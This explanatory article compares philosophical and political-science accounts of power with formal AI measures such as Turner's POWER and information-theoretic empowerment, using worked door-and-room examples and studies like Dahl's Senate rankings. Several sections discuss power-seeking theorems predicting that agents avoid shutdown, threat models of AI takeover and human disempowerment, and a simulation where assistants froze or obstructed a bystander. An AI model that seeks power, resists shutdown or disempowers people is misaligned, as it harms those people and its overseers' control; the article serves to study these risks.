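# Concepts of power in social science and philosophy compared with formal measures of power in AI research

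## How AI research measures power

In social science and philosophy, power is roughly the ability of a person or group to bring about outcomes, or to affect what other people do, want or are able to do. Scholars have disagreed for decades about which of these abilities matters most, whether power exists when nobody uses it, and whether it has to belong to anyone in particular. AI researchers came to the same idea later. They apply a formal measure of power to a small model of a situation. The measure is a mathematical rule that gives an agent a number, or a ranking, for how much power it has. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a robot or a program.

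Researchers want a quantitative measure of power so they can predict whether AI systems will seek power and check whether people keep theirs. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reconstructs a leading argument for existential risk from AI and finds that it relies on a strong version of the claim that agents with very different goals will all pursue power because power helps with most goals. He thinks the existing theorems don't establish what the argument needs, but stating any such theorem requires a definition of power. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, also needed a working definition before they could look for signs of human disempowerment in transcripts of real conversations with AI assistants. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based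 Human Power*, name both concerns and conclude that each calls for a quantitative measure.

### States, actions and rewards

In a hypothetical example, a person, B, stands in a hall with four doors, each opening onto a different room. B has to go through one of them, and whoever enters a room stays there for good. A second person, A, may be able to affect B's choice but at first does nothing.

The standard AI model of a situation like this is a Markov decision process. It specifies the states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. The four-door example has five states, the hall and the four rooms. B has four actions in the hall, one per door, and can only stay put in a room. If the red door always opens onto the red room, choosing that door leads to the red room with probability 1. "Markov" means that these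 probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

A policy is a rule that specifies an action for each state, such as taking the red door when in the hall. To compare policies, the modeller needs a goal, which this framework represents as a reward function R that assigns a number to every state. If B wants to read, the library gets a high number and the boiler room a low one.

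Rewards arrive over time, so the modeller also chooses a discount rate, written γ (gamma), between 0 and 1. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as the same reward now, a reward two steps away γ² times as much, and so on. The value of a policy is the expected sum of these discounted rewards. The optimal value of a state, V*(s), is the highest value any policy can obtain starting from s. Suppose the library gives a reward of 0.9 per step, every other room gives less, the hall gives nothing, and γ is 0.9. B's best policy is to walk into the library and stay, which yields a discounted reward of 0.81 for the first step there, 0.729 for the next, and 8.1 in total.

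Power is supposed to concern what an agent could do whatever its goals, so the modeller has no particular goal to put in the model. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; conference version 2021) starts from a "rewardless" Markov decision process, which has states, actions and probabilities but no goal. Measures of power based on counting or information theory then leave goals out entirely, while average optimal value averages over many possible goals.

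### Counting reachable states

The simplest measure is a count:

N(s, n) = the number of different states that the agent could be in n steps after leaving s.

The count for B in the hall is 4, whatever the number of steps. It is 2 with two doors and 1 with one door.

Counting states allows for the fact that different actions may have the same result, which counting actions does not. If all four doors opened into the same room, B would have four actions but only one possible future. Counting actions may still seem more natural, and Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv consider it first in their 2005 conference paper *Empowerment*. They cite the board game Othello, where strategy advanced when players noticed the importance of "mobility", the number of moves open to a player at a given moment. They object that different actions may have the same result, and that a single action may have different results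 on different occasions.

Counting reachable states ignores how likely an agent is to reach each one. Turner and colleagues' formal definition of reachability covers any state that the agent has some positive probability of reaching, so a room the agent might stumble into once in a thousand attempts adds as much to the total as a room it can enter at will. If the definition required certainty instead, a room behind a door that works 99% of the time would add nothing.

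### Average optimal value

Turner and colleagues take their cue from a view they find in the philosophical literature, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. An optimal value already expresses how well an agent could serve one goal. Averaging it over many reward functions expresses how well the agent could do across a range of them, and after two corrections this average becomes the measure they call POWER:

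POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

E is the average over reward functions drawn from a probability distribution that the modeller picks. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, since the agent has no control over being there. Without the factor in front, which compensates for the length of the future, the sum would usually grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

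In the four-door example, B collects R(hall) at the first step and the chosen room's reward at every step after that. A reward of r at each of those later steps has a discounted total of r × γ/(1 − γ). An optimal B chooses the best room, so V*(hall) − R(hall) equals γ/(1 − γ) times the largest of the four room rewards. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ cancels the discounting, so the formula reduces to the average of that largest reward.

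If each room's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that all n rewards fall below x is xⁿ, so the largest has an average of n/(n + 1). Four doors therefore give a score of 4/5, two doors 2/3 and one door 1/2. Each extra door raises the score by less than the one before. If B could also stay in the hall forever, the five permanent options would give a score of 5/6. Turner and colleagues prove that no state can score higher than one from which the agent can reach every state in a single step and stay there, so 5/6 is the highest score possible in this five-state world.

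These numbers depend on the choice of distribution. If the modeller puts a reward of 1 on the red room and 0 everywhere else, a hall with only the red door scores 1, the same as the hall with all four doors. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that a distribution that rewards only a dead end gives the dead end the maximum score. They therefore compare two states under every relabelling of a distribution, meaning every way of swapping which states receive which rewards. If one state's options include a copy of the other's, at least as many relabellings favour the first state as favour the second. "More options, more power" is therefore a claim about most distributions, with every relabelling counted equally. Counting them equally is itself an assumption about goals.

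The word "optimal" causes a second problem. There is a policy under which a given person picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the person has the power to win the lottery. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues replace the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows. They imagine an agent that could end up in any of five final states, two of which can each be reached only by a single action among an astronomical number of others. With uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2, one that knows how to reach the three easy states scores 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five scores 5/6, even though the environment is the same in all three cases. The same correction would matter in the hall example if some of the doors had keypads and B did not know the codes.

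The measure supports a conditional prediction. Turner and colleagues prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, and that agents concerned with long-run average reward will tend to avoid being shut down. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extended the argument from perfect optimisers to a wider class of decision-makers whose behaviour changes with the goal they are given. But a state's higher power score does not by itself mean that more goals favour going there. In one small environment from the original paper, one move leads to a state with a score of 3/4 and another to a state with a score of 2/3, yet the second move is optimal with probability 2/3.

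### Information-theoretic empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues asked whether a single quantity could unite the sugar around a bacterium, the social rank of a chimpanzee and the money in a person's bank account, each of which expands what the organism can do next. In *Empowerment*, a survey of the work that followed, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) illustrate the intuition with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open.

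The measure they propose uses mutual information, which is the average amount that knowing one thing reveals about another. Suppose B chooses among the four doors at random, with equal chances, while a friend waits outside. To find out which door B took, the friend would need the answers to two yes-or-no questions, so the friend's uncertainty is two bits. Now the friend looks through the windows and sees B in the red room. If each door leads to its own room, no uncertainty is left, and the sight of the room has supplied two bits of information about the door. In general, for an action A and a later state S′,

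I(A; S′) = the sum, over all actions a and states s′, of p(a) × p(s′|a) × log₂[ p(s′|a) / p(s′) ].

Here p(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, p(s′|a) is the probability of state s′ after that action, and p(s′) is the overall probability of s′. In the hall, p(s′|a) is 1 for the matching room and p(s′) is 1/4, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

The result depends on B's habits. If B always takes the red door, then seeing B in the red room reveals nothing new, and the mutual information is 0, even though B could have gone elsewhere. A measure of power ought to reflect what B could do, so Klyubin and colleagues take the largest mutual information that any pattern of choice could produce. Communication engineers call this quantity channel capacity: it is the most information that a line can carry from sender to receiver. The agent's actions play the part of the message and the later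 state plays the part of the signal received. Over n steps, information-theoretic empowerment is

𝔈ₙ(s) = the maximum, over all probabilities for sequences of n actions, of I(A₁…Aₙ; Sₙ).

Four doors give 2 bits, two doors give 1 bit, and one door gives 0 bits, because B was certain to go through it.

In the original 2005 definition, Sₙ is what the agent senses, not the state of the world. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives any effect, that control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment, even though a neurosurgeon could observe it. If all four rooms were pitch dark and felt the same to the touch, B would score 0 under this definition. Many later authors, including Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, use the state itself.

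Salge and colleagues note that in a deterministic environment where the agent can sense which state it is in, information-theoretic empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states. It therefore ranks situations in the same order as the count does. Its more complicated formula becomes useful when actions are unreliable.

### When doors do not obey

Suppose first that whichever door B opens, B is equally likely to land in any of the four rooms. The friend then learns nothing about the door from seeing the room, so every logarithm in the formula is log₂ 1 = 0, and information-theoretic empowerment is 0. The count of states that B might reach is still 4. Average optimal value is 1/2, because B receives the reward of a random room, which is 1/2 on average.

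A faulty hall gives B partial control. The door leads where it should in 60% of cases, and in the other 40% B ends up in one of the four rooms at random. B therefore reaches the chosen room with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The average optimal value is 0.6 × 4/5 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.68. Information-theoretic empowerment is 2 bits minus the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the door is known. That uncertainty is about 1.36 bits, so empowerment is about 0.64 bits.

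| Hall | Reachable rooms | Information-theoretic empowerment | Average optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four working doors | 4 | 2 bits | 0.80 |
| Two working doors | 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| One working door | 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| Four doors that work 60% of the time | 4 | 0.64 bits | 0.68 |
| Four doors to random rooms | 4 | 0 bits | 0.50 |

The two-door hall and the faulty four-door hall rank differently depending on the measure. The faulty hall scores slightly higher on average optimal value, because a fair chance at the best of four rooms is worth a little more than a certain choice between two. The two-door hall, whose doors are reliable, scores much higher on information-theoretic empowerment. Neither ranking is mistaken, because the first measure captures how well B can expect to fare and the second captures how firmly B's choices determine what happens.

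The last row shows the weakness of average optimal value most clearly. B controls nothing in that hall but still scores 0.50, the same as a B with one working door. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, objects that the measure confuses control with expected luck, since a state scores highly if it brings large rewards regardless of what anyone does. A small change to the example supports this objection. A hall with a single door, leading to a room whose reward is always between 0.9 and 1, scores 0.95, well above the 0.80 for a free choice among four ordinary rooms.

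This is a smaller problem than it might seem when the measure is used as Turner and colleagues intended, to compare states within one world under even-handed assumptions about goals. When rewards follow the same distribution everywhere, the no-choice score is 1/2 for everyone and cancels out of the comparison. Subtracting it would also work, leaving 0.30 for the hall with four working doors and 0 for the random one. But subtraction is awkward when some rooms are better than others on average, because the modeller must then decide which room B would have reached without a choice.

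Information-theoretic empowerment has the opposite fault, because it counts any difference that B can make, whether or not anyone could care about it. If B can choose among four doors leading to cells that are identical except for the numbers on their walls, B still has the full 2 bits. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) object that this quantity has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals. Oberman similarly argues that we can know how many bits a person has lost without knowing what the person can still achieve by their own standards.

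All three measures also depend on how finely the modeller describes the world. If the modeller divides the red room into a hundred floor tiles and lets B step straight onto any of them, B gains only a choice of where to stand, but the count rises from 4 to 103. Information-theoretic empowerment rises from 2 bits to about 6.7, and average optimal value rises from 0.80 to 0.99 if each tile has its own independent reward.

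### What later work has changed

Turner and colleagues also objected that information-theoretic empowerment looks only at the moment n steps ahead. The modeller has to choose n, and in some environments the score alternates forever between odd and even n. The measure also ignores what happens before step n. Suppose that in each of two buildings, B walks down one of two corridors, then enters one of two rooms and stays there. In the first building each corridor leads to only one of the rooms, and in the second each corridor leads to both. B can be in either of two rooms after two steps in both buildings, so the 2005 measure gives 1 bit for each. But in the second building B can choose the corridor and the room separately, and average optimal value is higher there. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1/2, it is about 0.62 for the first building and 0.67 for the second.

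Work from 2025 and 2026 has adapted information-theoretic empowerment to agents that observe and react, tied it more closely to rewards and goals, and shifted attention from the AI system's power to that of the people around it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, for example, let the person observe each state before choosing the next action, and measure the information that the actions carry into the whole path, not only its endpoint. In a deterministic world, this equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable paths, which is 1 bit for the first building and 2 bits for the second, so the objection about corridors no longer applies.

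In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of empowerment. Potential empowerment, the channel capacity, measures what an agent could do. Effective empowerment, the mutual information that the agent's actual behaviour produces, measures what it is doing. An agent that could take any of four doors but always picks the red one has 2 bits of potential empowerment and no effective empowerment. Ji and colleagues prove that in worlds with finitely many states, potential empowerment sets a lower limit on how well an agent can adapt to a reward function it learns about only later, provided that the distribution of rewards has no preferred direction. Without that condition, an agent with high empowerment may be unable to adapt at all. In continuous worlds, an agent's empowerment can grow without bound while its ability to adapt stays arbitrarily small.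 Researchers had hoped to use empowerment as a general proxy for being well prepared, but it works as one only under conditions that real goals may not meet.

Other researchers have tried to replace the older measures. Heitzig and Potham define goal-attainment power, which sums how reliably a person can reach each of many possible goals. Oberman uses guaranteed value, the best result a person can secure whatever the other party does. Oberman also defines a more basic ordering of sets of achievable futures, which requires no assumption about which goals are likely.

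### One agent and its surroundings

The count, average optimal value and information-theoretic empowerment all describe a single agent facing an environment. Turner and colleagues left for future work the question of whether, when and why an agent that seeks POWER tends to disempower other agents around it. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, report that most work on information-theoretic empowerment has also dealt with one agent at a time. They extend the measure to several agents by treating the others' actions as interference with the effect of each agent's own actions on its future. In their simulation of two mechanically coupled agents, each seeking its own empowerment, the pair settled into dominance when one was stronger and into cooperation when they were about equally strong.

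Unless the modeller takes a step of that kind, other people affect the calculation only through the transition probabilities. If A bolts three of the hall's doors, B's scores fall to 1 room, 0 bits and 0.50, the same as in the hall with one working door. If A instead follows B's choice 60% of the time and otherwise sends B to a random room, B's scores match those of the faulty hall. A rusted lock would produce the same scores as A's decision, and none of the scores depends on what A could have done instead.

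## Power to act and power over others

A's bolt and a rusted lock may produce the same scores, but most people would say that the bolt gives A some power over B. Political philosophers call this power-over, the ability to affect what another person does, wants or can do, for example by keeping B out of the library. They distinguish it from power-to, the ability to bring about outcomes, such as getting into the library.

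Hanna Pitkin distinguished power-to from power-over in *Wittgenstein and Justice* (1972). She noted that the word "power" descends from words meaning "to be able", and that a person may be able to accomplish something alone, whereas power over someone requires at least two people. Peter Morriss, in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987, revised 2002), likewise defined power as a capacity to effect outcomes. The feminist philosopher Amy Allen used both notions in her 1998 article "Rethinking Power". She defined power-to as an individual's ability to attain ends and power-over as the ability to constrain other people's choices in a nontrivial way. She added power-with, the ability of people to achieve things together. *Reconceptualizing solidarity as power from below* adopts her scheme because power-over helps explain how some groups dominate others and power-to helps explain how dominated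 people still manage to resist. It treats the three as facets of power that presuppose one another, rather than as separate kinds.

### An ability, its exercise and its sources

Morriss warned against two mistakes about power. The exercise fallacy equates power with its use. If B walks through the red door, B may also have been able to take another door. The vehicle fallacy equates power with whatever produces it. A key may enable B to open a door, but it gives B no power to do so if somebody has changed the lock. What people do and own is distinct from their power, but it is evidence about that power, and often the only evidence a researcher has.

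Dowding disputed the charge about vehicles in 2008, arguing that measuring power by resources is not a fallacy if one person's resources are measured relative to another's. For instance, a bidder's money wins an auction only if rival bidders have less.

Information-theoretic empowerment avoids the exercise fallacy because it is a maximum over patterns of choice, but Ji and colleagues' effective empowerment does not, because it depends on actual behaviour. Morriss also distinguishes ability, which is what a person could do if conditions were right, from "ableness", which is what the person can do in the conditions that actually hold. When A bolts a door, B can still walk and turn handles, so B keeps the ability to go through it but loses the ableness. All the formal measures use the transition probabilities of the actual hall, so they capture ableness.

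### One concept or two

Pamela Pansardi, a political theorist, argued in 2012 that power-to and power-over are not two concepts, because social power-to always involves power-over. Someone buying bread, for example, depends on the baker, and the offer of money changes what the baker has reason to do. In a passage quoted in *Conversation analysis and power*, Pansardi holds that both kinds of power "consist in the changing of someone else's incentive structure" and in obtaining a particular outcome. "Power to" and "power over" would then describe the same facts, with the first term emphasizing the outcome and the second emphasizing the other person.

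Morriss replied that this was a point about how much people depend on one another, not about the concept of power. A hermit who can light a fire has an ability that involves nobody else, and living among other people doesn't change what an ability is. He also wanted a narrower account of power-over. Without one, the customer seems to have power over the baker merely by being able to pay. Pansardi answered that a relational reading fits how social and political theorists use the word. She may be right about their usage, but the hermit example still shows that power-to does not always require power-over.

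In *The Grammar of Social Power*, Abizadeh (2023) finds both traditions in Thomas Hobbes. In 1640, Hobbes wrote that power is the excess of one person's power over another's, since equal powers that oppose each other cancel out. In *Leviathan* (1651), he defined power as a person's means of obtaining some future good. Abizadeh takes power-to as the basic notion. He argues that theorists reduce all social power to power-over because they confuse power-over with the capacity to get one's way despite resistance. Either can exist without the other. A candidate who wins an election succeeds despite the resistance of the other side's voters without getting any of them to do anything, and a leader may direct followers who never resist.

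Because other people can help as well as resist, Abizadeh defines an agent's social power, within a given social structure, as the capacity to bring about outcomes with the assistance of some agents and despite the resistance of others. Either group may be empty. Kolodny (2023), in *Partners and Patients*, objects that this makes every power of an agent a social power, including the hermit's power to make a fire with no one helping or resisting. He replaces resistance in the definition with "patients", the people whom the agent affects in bringing about the outcome.

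In the standard formal measures, helpers, opponents and patients all end up inside the transition probabilities.

### A lamp and a lever

Suppose A has a switch for one lamp and acts while B is still standing in the hall. The lamp can be on or off, so A's information-theoretic empowerment is 1 bit. If A also has a switch for a second lamp, A can produce four combinations of light, and empowerment rises to log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If A instead has the first switch and a lever that sends B into either the red room or the blue room, A can produce four combinations of lamp and room, so empowerment is again 2 bits.

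The same is true of the other measures. With either device, the number of reachable states rises from 2 to 4, and average optimal value under independent uniform rewards rises from 2/3 to 4/5.

These measures, then, count power-over as a kind of power-to, as many philosophers in Morriss's tradition do. B's location is one of the things A can arrange. But A's score does not depend on whether A controls a lamp or a person, or on whether B wanted to go to the red room or dreaded it.

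The measure also does not distinguish B's resistance from an electrical fault. If B struggles and ends up in the room A chose only 80% of the time, and in the other room 20%, the lever adds about 0.28 bits instead of 1. A loose wire that left the second lamp in the wrong setting 20% of the time would reduce A's score by the same amount. Under the original, sensor-based definition, the lever adds nothing if A cannot tell which room B is in.

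The difference between the two devices appears once the modeller calculates B's score too, just after A has acted:

| What A controls | A's empowerment | B's empowerment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One lamp | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Two lamps | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| One lamp and the lever | 2 bits | 0 bits |

### Whether one party's gain is another's loss

Arguments about AI often move quickly from the claim that AI systems will gain power to the claim that people will lose it. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* examines that step using the distinction between power-to and power-over, and separates three forms of human disempowerment. Bales defines domination as being under someone's illegitimate power-over, and concentrates on cases where the power is exercised, though other philosophers also count unused power. Incapacitation is a loss of power-to, in particular the capacity to build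 a flourishing life. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation. People could be disenfranchised and still live well, as in Bales's example of humanity keeping control of Earth but having no say in the civilisation that AI systems build across the rest of the galaxy.

Having power over people does not always disempower them. Bales uses Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the players train and who plays in which position. The players consent, and the coach uses this authority to develop their skills and careers. The coach has power over them, but it would be odd to call them disempowered.

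It is harder to settle what makes power-over illegitimate. Allen points to a stricter view, on which power-over is domination unless the powerful party exercises it for the other's benefit, and a looser one, on which it is not domination if the other does in fact benefit. An AI system that directs people's work purely for its own ends but pays them well would dominate them on the stricter view and perhaps not on the looser one. Bales prefers the stricter view. No formal measure from the previous section helps answer this question, since the lever is worth 1 bit to a trusted coach and a kidnapper alike.

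Bales then tests the claim that power has a "dual nature", meaning that whenever one party gains power another loses it. This is true of domination, because nobody can dominate without someone being dominated, but not of power-to. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer may grow rich and gain power-to, and the patients who recover gain it as well. The quick argument about AI therefore uses "power" in two senses. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that it is useful for many goals. That reason concerns power-to, but only power-over guarantees that someone else loses power.

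He avoids the phrase "zero-sum" because it would require a common unit for adding up gains and losses. Bits provide such a unit, at least in a small model, and the results support his conclusion. A gains 1 bit from either device in the table, while B loses nothing from one and 2 bits from the other. Even when A's gain causes B a loss, the two amounts can differ.

Bales thinks there are better arguments that AI would disempower humans, but they need more premises. AI systems might acquire power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. This requires capabilities within a certain range, because a weak system could not control people, and a vastly stronger one might gain little from their work and face little threat from them. The argument is also strongest if force serves the system better than trade. Alternatively, AI systems might take resources that people need without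 ever directing anyone. This danger depends largely on whether the systems have goals so open-ended that more resources are always useful. Bales considers the existing arguments for the strongest of these assumptions speculative and the matter unsettled.

### Which power an AI system would seek

Levinstein and Rushing (2023) divide power differently in *Robustness and Resource Control*, by asking what an AI system with goals would have reason to pursue. Resource control is the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity, from oxygen to money, and it includes directing other people's decisions and movements. The president of the United States, for example, has a great deal of it. Resource control combines power-to and power-over, and it is the kind of power that matters most for human survival.

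Their notion of goal-robust power is the ability to achieve one fixed goal even if something unexpected happens. If two travellers are taking the bus to the airport and only one has money for a taxi should the bus break down, that traveller has more goal-robust power. Chess players seek something similar when they control the centre of the board long before they can see how to win. Goal-agnostic power is being well placed to get what one wants, as judged by an observer who does not know what that is. Being president is only moderately useful by this standard, since it would hinder anyone who wanted to play professional baseball or avoid the press.

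Average optimal value comes closest to goal-agnostic power, and both depend on somebody's assumptions about which goals are likely. Goal-robust power can rank situations in the opposite order. Suppose that each of the hall's four doors jams independently 10% of the time, and that B can try another door if one is stuck. If each door leads to a different room, a B who wants to reach the library succeeds 90% of the time. If two doors lead to the library and two to the kitchen, B succeeds 99% of the time. Yet average optimal value is lower in the second hall, at about 0.66 compared with 0.78, if a B stuck in the hall counts as getting nothing.

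Levinstein and Rushing argue that an AI system with distant goals would predictably seek goal-robust power. Whether that would lead it to seize resources depends on its actual goals and capabilities, and they are largely agnostic about both. They personally estimate a 25% probability that an advanced system would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

Thorstad finds a similar gap in the mathematics. The leading power-seeking theorem, from Turner and colleagues, does not use "power" in any of Bales's three senses. It defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, which an agent could want in order to benefit humanity. To get from there to human disempowerment, Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people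 might reduce an agent's own options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. The theorem may still be useful for predicting what agents will do about their own options, but predicting what happens to other people's options requires a model that includes those people.

### Helping one person at another's expense

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, did this with simulated assistants. Each world is a five-by-five grid containing walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an AI assistant. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal square, with boxes blocking their way, and when one of them arrives, a new goal appears elsewhere. The researchers trained the assistant to help only the user. One version tried to raise the user's effective empowerment, measured three steps ahead, and the other inferred the user's current goal and acted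 to further it.

To measure harm to the bystander, they added up the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode, first with an assistant that moved at random and then with the trained one. If the total was lower with the trained assistant, that assistant had disempowered the bystander. They generated 100 layouts for each of four types of assistant. The share of layouts with disempowerment was:

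| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

More capable assistants did not always do more damage. The training objective made no significant difference to the damage done by the two weaker types of assistant, but it made a large difference for the two stronger types. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and used freezing to remove it. The other assistant already expected the bystander to move randomly when it estimated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to freeze anyone.

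The training did not reward the assistant for harming the bystander. In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up staying on the bystander's goal. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, which the assistant left in place because freeing the bystander never helped the user. These cases fit Bales's point that one party's growing power-to can harm another party without any attempt to control them, whereas the freezing is closer to power-over.

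Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where an assistant trained only on the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander, the joint version raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user collected significantly less reward. The researchers chose to weight the two equally, and they see no ground truth about whose empowerment should count for more.

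The size of the effect depends on the comparison. A random assistant will sometimes knock a trapped bystander's box aside, so a trained assistant that does nothing about the box counts as disempowering, although the bystander is no worse off than at the start. Using effective empowerment also repeats the exercise fallacy that Morriss described. If B always heads for the red room, A can bolt the other three doors without lowering B's effective empowerment, which was already 0.

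Comparing B's scores can also miss power-over entirely. Suppose a trained assistant holds the lever and always sends B to the red room, whereas a random assistant would have sent B to either the red room or the blue one. B's own actions make no difference in either case, so B scores 0 bits under both assistants and the calculated loss is zero, even though the trained assistant decides where B goes. To detect that kind of control, a measure has to track how B's movements vary with A's choices.

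## Getting others to do what they would not otherwise do

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl measured A's power over B by the extent to which A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He compared two people giving orders to traffic. A man who stands on a street corner and commands drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman does have power over drivers when he makes them turn off at a junction where most traffic goes straight ahead.

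He thought a fuller statement should specify four things, which he illustrated with an American president and the Senate. The base of A's power is whatever A can exploit to affect B, such as a president's veto, patronage or charm. (A study of a nation's war potential is a study of bases.) The means are what A does with the base, such as threatening a veto or promising a judgeship. The scope consists of the responses A can get from B, such as passing a bill or holding hearings. The amount is a difference between two probabilities, for a given means w and response x:

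M = P(B does x | A does w) − P(B does x | A does not do w) = p₁ − p₂

The vertical bar means "given that", and M stands for the German *Macht*, "power". If the Senate votes to raise taxes with probability 0.4 after a televised appeal from the president and 0.1 without one, M is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. For the lever that sends B into the red room or the blue room, M for B being in the red room is 1 − 0 = 1, the maximum, because B's location depends entirely on A's choice.

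### A student and a book

Dahl's main example is a student called Jones, who has a 1% chance of reading *The Great Transformation* over the holidays. If Dahl asks him to read it and the chance is still 1%, the amount of power, M, is 0.01 − 0.01 = 0, so Dahl has no power over Jones's holiday reading by asking. If Dahl then threatens to fail Jones unless he reads the book, the chance rises to 99% and M = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. The base of this power is Dahl's right to fail Jones, the means is the threat, and the scope is Jones's reading of that one book over the holidays.

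Dahl added two conditions that are not in the formula. There must be some connection between A and B, and A's act must come before B's response. He imagined a company president whose officials comply with every new policy as soon as he announces it. But each policy turns out to have come from the head of sales, so the order of events suggests that the head of sales is in charge, not the president.

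M can also be negative. If Dahl's son would have stayed at home on Saturday, but always goes swimming when his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn, M is 0 − 1 = −1. Dahl called this negative power and thought the Legion of Decency, a Catholic group that condemned films, sometimes had it over cinema audiences. M does not depend on A's intentions, so it is still −1 even though the father didn't intend to send his son swimming. The researcher only has to decide which response counts as the positive direction.

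### Why Dahl rejected a single scale

Two people's power can be compared cleanly using M, Dahl's measure of power, only if they seek the same response from the same kind of respondent. Dahl could, with near certainty, get ten students to attend a Friday afternoon examination when they would rather have left for New York. The New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. Dahl thought the question of who had more power had no answer, because the two cases differ in scope, number of respondents and change in probability, and he saw no valid way to combine the three.

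Differences in scope alone make power hard to compare. Suppose that Dahl can induce his son to take a bath and brush his teeth every evening, and a neighbour can induce his own son to bring him breakfast in bed. Dahl induces more responses, but it is not obvious that he has more power. Counting respondents raises the same problem, since influencing 49 undergraduates on federal aid to education is hardly equivalent to influencing 49 senators. Dahl concluded that researchers have to decide which responses and people are comparable in light of what they are studying. They can then use M to rank the actors. If Lyndon Johnson, as majority leader, could raise from 0.6 to 0.8 the probability that two-thirds of Democratic senators would back the aid, and Dahl's efforts would leave it at 0.6, Johnson had more power over them on that issue.

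### Ranking the Senate

Dahl, James March and David Nasatir tried to apply the idea to the 34 senators who held office continuously from early 1946 to late 1954. They wanted to rank the senators by influence over the Senate's decisions, separately for foreign policy and for tax and economic policy.

In principle, a senator can work for a bill, work against it or do nothing, and the bill then passes with probability p₁, p₂ or p₃. The senator's power when working for bills is p₁ − p₃, and when working against them p₃ − p₂. Dahl added the two and called the total M*:

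M* = (p₁ − p₃) + (p₃ − p₂) = p₁ − p₂

The researchers left out the case in which the senator does nothing. This was convenient, because nobody had systematically recorded what senators did before votes. The researchers had only the roll calls, the official lists of who voted for and against each bill, so they took each senator's vote as evidence of what he had done beforehand.

They then compared senators in pairs, calculating how often the Senate passed bills that both senators favoured, that both opposed, or that only one favoured. This let them hold one senator's position fixed and see what difference the other's made. Ordinarily, Senator George counted as more powerful than Senator Knowland if bills passed more often with George in favour and Knowland opposed than the other way round. Thirty-four senators make 561 possible pairs, of which the researchers tabulated 158 for foreign policy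 and 206 for tax and economic policy.

The rankings fitted Dahl's general expectations and showed why scope matters. Byrd and Millikin, long-serving members of the Finance Committee, ranked high on taxes and low on foreign policy. Green, a long-serving member of the Foreign Relations Committee, had the opposite pattern. Only George, Hoey and Maybank ranked high on both.

Dahl identified the flaw in the method, which he called the problem of the chameleon. Suppose a senator takes no position in advance, guesses how the majority will vote and votes the same way. If he always guesses correctly, every bill he votes for passes and every bill he votes against fails. His M* is then 1, the highest possible score, although the Senate has power over him and he has none over it. A "satellite" is a chameleon who copies one colleague. If Hoey had followed George on every issue, he would have ranked as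 high as George without influencing anyone. Dahl stressed that he had no evidence that Hoey did this.

The formal solution is to count chameleon behaviour as doing nothing. This requires observations of what senators did before the roll call, which the researchers lacked. Dahl ended the article with an imaginary dialogue in which a strict "operationalist" proposes giving up the general concept of power because every set of data yields a different concept. A theorist replies that M is still useful as a standard for identifying flaws in the substitutes. The chameleon case supports the theorist's position, since the high score looks mistaken only to someone who already has a better idea of what the score should measure.

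### Who governed New Haven

Dahl's best-known study of power, *Who Governs?* (1961), which did not use roll calls, asked who actually rules in a city where nearly every adult can vote but people have very unequal resources for influencing decisions. He studied New Haven, where in 1957 the fifty largest property owners, fewer than one taxpayer in 1,600, held nearly a third of the assessed value of all property. According to a contemporary review, *Democracy's Power Structure*, Dahl used interviews and public records to try to identify everyone involved in decisions between 1955 and 1959 in three areas: party nominations, urban redevelopment and public education.

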